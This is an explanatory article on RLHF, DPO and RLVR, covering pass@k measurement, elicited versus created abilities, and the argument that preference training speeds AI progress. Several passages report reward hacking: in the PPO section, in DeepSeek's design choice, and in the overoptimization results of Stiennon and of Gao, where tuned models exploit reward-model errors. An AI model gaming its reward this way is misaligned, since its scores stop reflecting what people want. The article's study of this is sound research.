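# Capability gains from RLHF beyond the base model, and their effect on the pace of AI

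## What are base models, RLHF and capability externalities?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released later that year, in nearly the same way. OpenAI's Alignment team built InstructGPT with the stated aim of making models act as users intend.

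Some AI safety researchers argue that RLHF makes models more capable. They think safety research on RLHF has therefore had the unwelcome side effect of speeding up AI development and intensifying competition between companies.

### Pretraining and the base model

Every large language model starts with pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust a neural network until it predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) well from the tokens before it. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, a model with parameters $\theta$ gives a text $s = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$ the probability

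$$p_\theta(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

and pretraining looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average of $-\log p_\theta(s)$ over the training text as small as possible. The result, before anyone trains it further, is the base model. Post-training covers everything that comes after.

A base model continues text, which is often a poor way of answering a question. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, some dated news and an entry about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models produced the right name, but only Tülu 3 gave it in a form that a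 user would want.

The web also contains bad answers, and a good predictor has to learn those too. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its replies about it. The same goes for code, where the training data contains common programming mistakes as well as rarer, high-quality work. On this view, much of post-training is selecting from the wide range of behaviour that the base model already has.

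### The RLHF pipeline

The standard recipe comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write these answers and trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with them. SFT uses the same prediction task as pretraining, but on different text. Its drawback is that someone has to write each answer. As Liu and colleagues point out, qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to copy, and most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

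So the next step is to collect comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave the team between 6 and 36 comparisons.

The team then fitted a reward model to these comparisons. They took an SFT model, removed its final layer and trained it to give out a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The link between these numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

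$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices as likely as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer would change none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by convention, and they used the average score of the human demonstrations.

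The language model learns from the reward model's estimate of human preferences, which is only roughly accurate. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose data was held out of training.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT team used another 31,000 prompts, this time with no human labels at all. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

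$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that $\pi$ gives. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as $\pi$ favours answers that the SFT model would seldom give. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the language model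 tends to give only a few high-scoring answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the ideal tuned model takes the SFT model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores two points above a rival sees its odds against that rival rise about sevenfold. An answer with zero probability under the SFT model keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Real training only approximates this solution, since PPO works from samples and stops early. The formula does show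 that the starting point counts for a great deal, and that the starting point of the RL step is the SFT model. Anyone who compares a finished RLHF model with its base model is measuring both stages at once.

RLHF does not improve every ability. Ouyang and colleagues found that scores fell during the RL step on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing pretraining text into the updates.

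### Two relatives: DPO and RLVR

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective by a shorter road. Taking logarithms in the exact solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two language models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss that needs only the comparisons and the two models:

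$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Like RLHF, DPO learns from people's choices between answers, but it has no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. The language model also doesn't need to write new answers during training. "Preference tuning" covers both RLHF and DPO.

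Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses reinforcement learning without human preferences. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. They kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a small program that gives a fixed reward (they chose 10) for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Their training set had about 30,000 prompts, which were either mathematics problems with known answers or instructions with constraints that a program could check. They found that the program's reward worked better alone than with a reward model's scores added to it.

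The Chinese company DeepSeek made a similar choice on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained on mathematics, coding and logic tasks. Its reward was the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for following the required answer format, both computed by rules. The developers did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs.

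Preference tuning and RLVR share most of their mathematics but get their information from different sources. Preference tuning uses a reward model that reflects what people like, including things they like for bad reasons, while RLVR uses a checker that tests whether the answer is right. With a checker, a model can keep learning on problems that no human rater could judge by eye, provided that somebody can write the check.

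Finished models are usually trained with both. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. According to the RLHF Book, DeepSeek-R1, the full model that followed R1-Zero, ended its training with a round that mixed verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. In early 2023, people used "RLHF" loosely to mean most of post-training. Lambert now describes it as one part among several, with RLVR taking a growing share of the effort. If a 2026 model beats its base model, we can't tell from the margin alone how much of the gain came from human preferences.

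### Capability externalities

Economists use "externality" for an effect of an activity on people who had no part in it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to thinking about existential risk from AI, applies the term to safety research. General capabilities, in the paper's sense, include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make sequences of decisions in typical environments. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to improve model A's score on some measure of safety. The researcher might produce model B, which scores better on that measure but is no more capable than A, or model C, which scores better and is also more capable. The extra capability in C is a capability externality.

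Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat capability as bad in itself. A more intelligent model may avoid accidents that a weaker one would cause, but it may also do more damage, either on its own or when used by someone malicious. They object to C because its overall effect on safety is unclear, whereas B's is fairly clear. They recommend that researchers report both measurements so that readers can tell whether the balance between them has improved. Whether researchers should also avoid work with large externalities is a separate question.

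Preference learning is one of the main methods Hendrycks and Mazeika suspect of increasing general capabilities, because "users prefer smarter models". When people compare answers to requests for summaries, facts or code, they tend to pick the one a more capable system would write. Training on those choices therefore tends to make a model more capable, even when its makers describe the project as teaching it human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that search engines, recommender systems and translation services had long used human feedback to improve performance. They would rather see researchers model intrinsic goods and the factors that make an act right or wrong, because they expect that work to increase capabilities less.

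InstructGPT fits their description of the problem quite well. The prompts in its comparison data were mostly ordinary requests from customers. About 46% asked for a piece of text, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted during training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first. (For the final evaluation, they asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead.) Much of what the reward model was trained to favor was therefore usefulness.

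Still, Hendrycks and Mazeika support their point about preferences with general arguments, and they do not measure how much capability RLHF adds to a language model. The data they plot on the link between safety and capability come from image classifiers, and compare accuracy with detection of unusual inputs.

### The argument in three claims

By early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, critics of RLHF had a compressed version of the argument in circulation among AI safety researchers. It packs three claims into a couple of sentences:

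1. Reinforcement learning already makes models more capable than the base models they start from.
2. It could raise capability a great deal more, and go much further than imitation can.
3. It has already shortened timelines, the estimates of how long remains until AI of a given power exists, and will go on doing so.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Testing for a gain over the base model requires comparing the two models on the same tasks. The base model has to be prompted carefully, because a model that gives the correct answer and then keeps writing may fail the test. The claim about imitation concerns the limits of a training method, so neither a high nor a low score today settles it. Testing that claim requires an explanation of what a model can learn from scores on its own attempts that it could not learn from examples, and experiments that look for the difference.

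Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition compares one model with another and does not refer to time, so even a large capability externality does not by itself speed up AI development. Showing that it did requires evidence that developers used the gain, that it changed what they built or how much they invested, and that they would not have found the same thing at about the same time without the safety researchers.

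In early 2023, readers took the critics' phrase "reinforcement learning" to mean RLHF. RLVR has since become a major part of post-training. Its successes are evidence about reinforcement learning in general, but not evidence that training on human preferences makes a model more capable. They are relevant to the charge against safety research only if work on RLHF helped lead to RLVR.

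## What does it mean for a tuned model to exceed its base model?

Anyone who says that RLHF makes a model more capable than its base has to say how they compared the two. Researchers use at least four measures, and the same tuned model can score higher than its base on one and lower on another.

### Four yardsticks

The simplest way to compare a tuned model with its base model is to give both the same questions, let each answer once, and count the correct answers. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) points out that many deployed systems give a single response, so this score is close to what users experience. However, a base model that can solve a problem but presents the answer badly can score as low as one that can't solve it.

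A fairer test compares the tuned model with a well-prompted base model. The tester might add a few solved examples, or a rule for cutting off the text once the answer is complete. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) stopped each sample when the model started a new function or class, because it would otherwise have kept writing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with models trained by RLVR, but deliberately left out solved examples in case they changed how the base models reasoned. The base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical replies, so their first-attempt scores are probably lower than they would be with good prompting.

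Pass@k gives each model k attempts at every problem and counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. When k is in the hundreds, this includes problems that a model can solve but usually doesn't.

The most demanding test is whether the tuned model solves any problem that the base model never solves within a feasible number of attempts. This requires comparing the two models problem by problem, because pass@k can hide such a gain. If training enables the model to solve three new problems but leaves it unable to solve ten old ones, pass@k falls even though the model has learned to do something its base could not.

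### Calculating pass@k

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Testers don't know $p$. The obvious shortcut is to estimate it from some samples and put the estimate into the formula, but Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased answer. They instead draw $n$ samples for each problem, with $n \geq k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

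$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. Suppose one of ten samples is correct. Half of the possible sets of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. The shortcut would give $1 - 0.9^5$, or 0.41.

Now take a test with two problems. The base model solves problem A with probability 0.3 and problem B with probability 0.02. The tuned model solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B. Their average scores are:

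| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

On a single attempt, the tuned model scores almost three times as high as the base model. The base model overtakes it at the seventh attempt, because more attempts keep improving the base model's chances on B but can't raise the tuned model's score any further.

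Something similar happens with real models. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL, an RLVR-trained model, with its base model on a set of puzzles named leg_counting. ProRL solved 28% of them in one attempt and the base model 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL reached 30% and the base model 40%. Yue and colleagues found such crossovers widely in RLVR models, although *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a different training objective kept pass@k above the base model's in most of its tests. All of these results concern RLVR. Pass@k requires a way to mark answers as correct, and many chatbot requests, such as drafting a letter, have no correct answer.

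### Weaknesses of pass@k

A model's score depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model strays from its most likely next token. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, since many attempts help only if they differ. Testing the base and tuned models at a single temperature may therefore favor one of them.

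Lucky guesses are a bigger problem where answers are short. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and 16 guesses have a 99% chance of including the right answer. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison. Guessing can also work in competition mathematics. Answers on the AIME, an American contest that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 64% of the problems. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found signs of inflated pass@k scores on the 2025 contest.

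Hand checks suggest that guessing explains some, but not all, of the correct answers that models rarely produce. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) examined solutions whose correct answer a model had given only once in 256 samples, where luck was most likely. It rated 44% of these solutions fully correct, while 16% reached the right answer by a wrong method. The rest had smaller mistakes or gaps in the explanation. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one sample had valid reasoning and the right answer.

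Reading thousands of solutions by hand is slow, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses another language model as judge. Its measure, CoT-Pass@k, uses the formula above, but $c$ counts only the samples in which both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the steps a model writes before its answer) are correct. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by planting errors in solutions. The judges' verdicts depended mostly on whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and they did not reliably detect errors in the steps. Code gives firmer evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

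### What the KL penalty allows

The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows which answers tuning can make common. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, find it by rewriting the objective. For a single prompt, with $\pi_0$ as the starting model, the expected reward minus the KL penalty is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

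The terms $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimal model is $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The derivation is the same whether the reward comes from a learned reward model or a program that checks answers.

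Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A probability of 1% rises to about 99.6%, and a probability of 1 in 22,000 rises to about 50%, but a probability of 1 in a billion rises to only about 0.002%. A large jump in first-attempt accuracy can therefore come entirely from answers that the base model already gave occasionally.

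In theory, a weaker penalty would make the rarest answer more likely. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026), a rare answer overtakes a common one when its lead in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. For odds of one in a billion, that logarithm is about 20.7, but the lead divided by $\beta$ is only 10 here. Halving $\beta$ would raise it to 20 and the answer's final probability to about 33%.

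In practice, the model would probably not learn to give this answer, because the training algorithm learns only from answers the model produces. A million attempts at the prompt would have about a 0.1% chance of producing this one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns more generally that formulas for the end point of training are only suggestive of what happens in real runs.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how much reinforcement learning depends on the model sampling a success. Qu used supervised training to teach small language models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit (modulo ten), with a program to check their work. The models learned to do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then did not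 improve one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B. When Qu first showed that model 100 worked examples of combined problems, its success rate per attempt rose to 6%, and the same reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

Another model, Gemma-3-1B, was only an apparent exception to the rule. It had also failed every combined test problem, yet reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 48%. According to the training logs, Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Those rare successes, which the test had not detected, were enough for reinforcement learning to start from.

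Training can sometimes succeed even when a model starts with a score of zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that the starting model never fully solved. Training failed when the model earned a reward only for passing every test. Rewarding it for the share of tests passed gave it something to learn from, and the researchers later switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of the model's attempts fully solved a task, but by the end it solved nearly all the tasks. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a similar effect from mixing easier problems into the training set. RLHF reward models already give graded scores, so a slightly better answer can score higher than a poor one even when neither is good. Whether training on these scores produces useful gains depends on how well the reward model judges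 answers.

### Eliciting an ability or adding one

Sceptics of post-training often say that a tuned model's good answers were "already in the base model's distribution", which, taken literally, is true of any answer. A language model uses the softmax function to convert its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every possible string has some probability, including correct proofs of theorems that nobody has yet proved. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even choosing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular 100-token answer this way is 1 in $10^{500}$.

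The claim becomes useful once it specifies limits on sampling, search and training. Li and Liu define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within such limits. Post-training elicits an ability when it makes behaviour in that set more reliable, and creates one when it brings new behaviour into the set. By this definition, making the 1% answer in the worked example more common is elicitation, whereas making the one-in-a-billion answer common would create an ability.

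Li and Liu argue that the training method alone doesn't determine whether a model gains new abilities or gets better at using those it has. Supervised fine-tuning can add an ability if the examples come from a stronger model or a long search, while reinforcement learning that stays close to its starting point mostly elicits existing abilities. They expect reinforcement learning to add abilities when it is combined with something that widens the range of attempts, such as search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps. Their boundary between adding and eliciting depends on how many attempts are feasible. An answer that turns up once in 100,000 attempts may be accessible to a large company but not to a student, so anyone who claims that training "only elicits" should state how many attempts they have in mind.

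First-attempt scores can't reveal the difference. Two models may both score zero on a task, one because it lacks the ability and the other because it hasn't understood what the tester wants. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the training examples have to supply. Their quantity is

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big],$$

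where $\ell_i$ is the model's prediction loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose that two models start with a loss of 2 bits per example and finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. If one of them drops to 0.1 after ten examples, it has absorbed 19 bits. If the other needs 500, it has absorbed 950. They finish with the same score, but the first looks much more like a model that had the ability all along. Donoway and colleagues develop the measure for supervised learning and illustrate it with toy models, so it does not yet give a verdict on RLHF.

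### Which yardstick matters

For most users, first-attempt accuracy matters most. They can't check 256 answers, and asking for that many would be slow and expensive. Pass@k measures how often a user would get a correct answer if a perfect checker picked the best of k attempts. Such a checker is realistic for a programmer with a good set of tests but not for someone asking for medical advice. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that completes each step correctly 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. Training that only elicits existing abilities could therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

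The right measure of capability for assessing risk depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone looking for a flaw in software on their own computer can try thousands of times and keep whatever works, so a base model's pass@k may be a better measure of the danger than its first answer. Where one mistake would expose an attacker, reliability matters more. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to elicit an ability that a developer has left latent, using little data and computing power, whereas teaching a missing ability takes more information. A safety test that records only first attempts could miss a latent ability. Success on problems that the base model never solves would mean that post-training had raised the limit on what the model can do.

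Testing the externality argument requires more than one measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy on typical tasks as a general capability, so a higher first-attempt score qualifies even if the base model would have found the same answers in 256 tries, or overtakes the tuned model when both get many tries. A more relevant defence of RLHF would be that developers could have got the same gain from a better prompt, which researchers can test by comparing the tuned model with a well-prompted base model. If the tuned model still does better, they can express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match it. The critics also claim that reinforcement learning can go well beyond imitation. To support this, they need evidence that it can solve problems that neither the base model nor a model trained on examples can solve within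 a feasible budget.

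## How can training on preferences teach more than imitation does?

In supervised fine-tuning, the demonstrators' skill roughly limits what a model can learn from them. Preference training only requires people to recognise a better answer, and many people can pick the funnier of two jokes even if they could never write a good one.

### What imitation leaves out

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives several reasons why imitation falls short of what developers want. Its loss function does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the bad ones. Finally, the model learns by continuing text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes, a mismatch called exposure bias. *Why RLHF* (2024), a blog post, argues that RLHF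 can reduce this bias because the model trains on its own answers, learning from the low scores of bad ones as well as the high scores of good ones. A reward model makes this practical by using what it learned from a few thousand human comparisons to score every new answer.

Suppose a demonstrator writes an excellent answer 20% of the time. A perfect imitator does the same. If a judge who always recognises excellence picks the best of 16 answers from the imitator, the result is excellent 97% of the time, and reinforcement learning can train the model to write such answers usually. At that point the model only matches the demonstrator's excellent answers. It can surpass them if training continues, because a model that usually writes excellent answers will occasionally write an even better one, which the judge can also pick out. The KL penalty limits how far the model can improve this way.

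### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The clearest case of preferences teaching a new ability predates RLHF for chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. For example, a person can't easily show a robot with a non-human body how to move.

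Their system started from an untrained neural network, which moved a simulated robot more or less at random. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, allowing for a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Reinforcement learning trained the robot to raise its predicted reward. These steps ran at the same time, so the person kept seeing clips of the robot's latest behaviour and the reward model kept learning from new choices.

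A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. They used 800 comparisons to teach a second robot to move forward on one leg.

A backflip has no numerical score, so Christiano and colleagues also tested their system on eight standard robotics tasks that have scores, which they hid from it. With 700 human comparisons per task, the system did nearly as well as reinforcement learning trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

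The backflip is a created ability by Li and Liu's definition, since a random network would almost never perform one. But the task suited the method well, because the robot could easily make a huge number of attempts and a person can see that half a flip is closer to a backflip than a fall is. A random network that produces text would give raters only gibberish to compare, so the experiments on language all start from a pretrained model. This makes it harder to tell a new ability from an old one.

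### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3-style models on about 123,000 Reddit posts to imitate the short summaries that the posters had written. They then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model and ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Raters preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. Some of the advantage came from length, because the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries that covered more of each post. Between two models with 6.7 billion parameters each, length explained about a third of the gap between preference training and imitation. Even after a correction for length, raters preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries to the users' own about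 65% of the time.

The preference-trained models also summarized news articles well, though they had never trained on them. The 6.7-billion-parameter version did nearly as well as a model of the same size that had learned from human summaries of news. This suggests that the preference-trained model had learned something about good summaries in general.

Even so, beating a Reddit user's summary of their own post doesn't show that a model can beat a skilled writer. The comparison with the larger imitation model is also somewhat unfair to imitation, because that model learned only from the Reddit summaries, while the preference-trained models also benefited from thousands of hours of work by carefully instructed raters. A fairer test would spend the same effort on high-quality demonstrations, which Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford.

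### WebGPT and its demonstrators

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared a model with the people whose demonstrations it had learned from. They gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it to answer questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. People using the same browser supplied about 6,000 demonstrations. Raters made about 21,500 comparisons between the model's answers, and the researchers used about 16,000 of these to train the reward model.

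The researchers used the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the imitation model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, were:

| Answers compared | Raters preferred the former |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 vs the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 vs the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
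| Best of 64 vs imitation alone | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning vs imitation alone | 58% |

Nakano and colleagues conclude from the 56% that human feedback was essential, because they would not expect a model trained only to imitate to beat its demonstrators. They acknowledge that this could happen if the model made fewer random errors than the people it copied.

Nakano and colleagues' best model used no reinforcement learning. Instead, a reward model picked the best of 64 answers written by the imitation model, so it was selecting from abilities that were already there. Adding reinforcement learning to this selection brought little benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest that it made the answers less varied, which left the reward model with less to choose from. They also report that carefully tuning the imitation model closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the model trained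 with reinforcement learning.

Their figures allow a rough version of the test that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's reward score by about 0.13 points. A 58% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.32 points, or about two and a half doublings. Imitation would therefore have needed nearly six times as many demonstrations, or about 34,000, to match the gain from reinforcement learning, and more than 300,000 to match best-of-64. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, but it may well flatten as the model approaches its demonstrators' level.

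In 2023, people still disagreed about how large the advantage over imitation was. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay from that year, says that imitation learning "works nearly as well" for the products of the time. A commenter replied that good demonstrations for a chatbot would have been much harder to produce, and that developers would have had less control over details such as how it handles controversial subjects. On WebGPT's figures, much of the advantage is a saving in human effort, which matters a great deal to developers but doesn't show that imitation could never reach the same result.

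### Training too hard on the reward model

Long training against a reward model can end in reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training summarization models against an early reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

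Tracing the whole curve with human raters would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

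The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and its starting point, the curves for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast answers improve at first and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors lower the score. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and is back to zero when $d = 4$. For reinforcement learning,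 the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain disappears at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because training leads to answers unlike those the reward model has seen. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, the reward model may have learned to reward length. The tuned model then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy score is real. The true score then rises more slowly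 than the proxy score but never falls.

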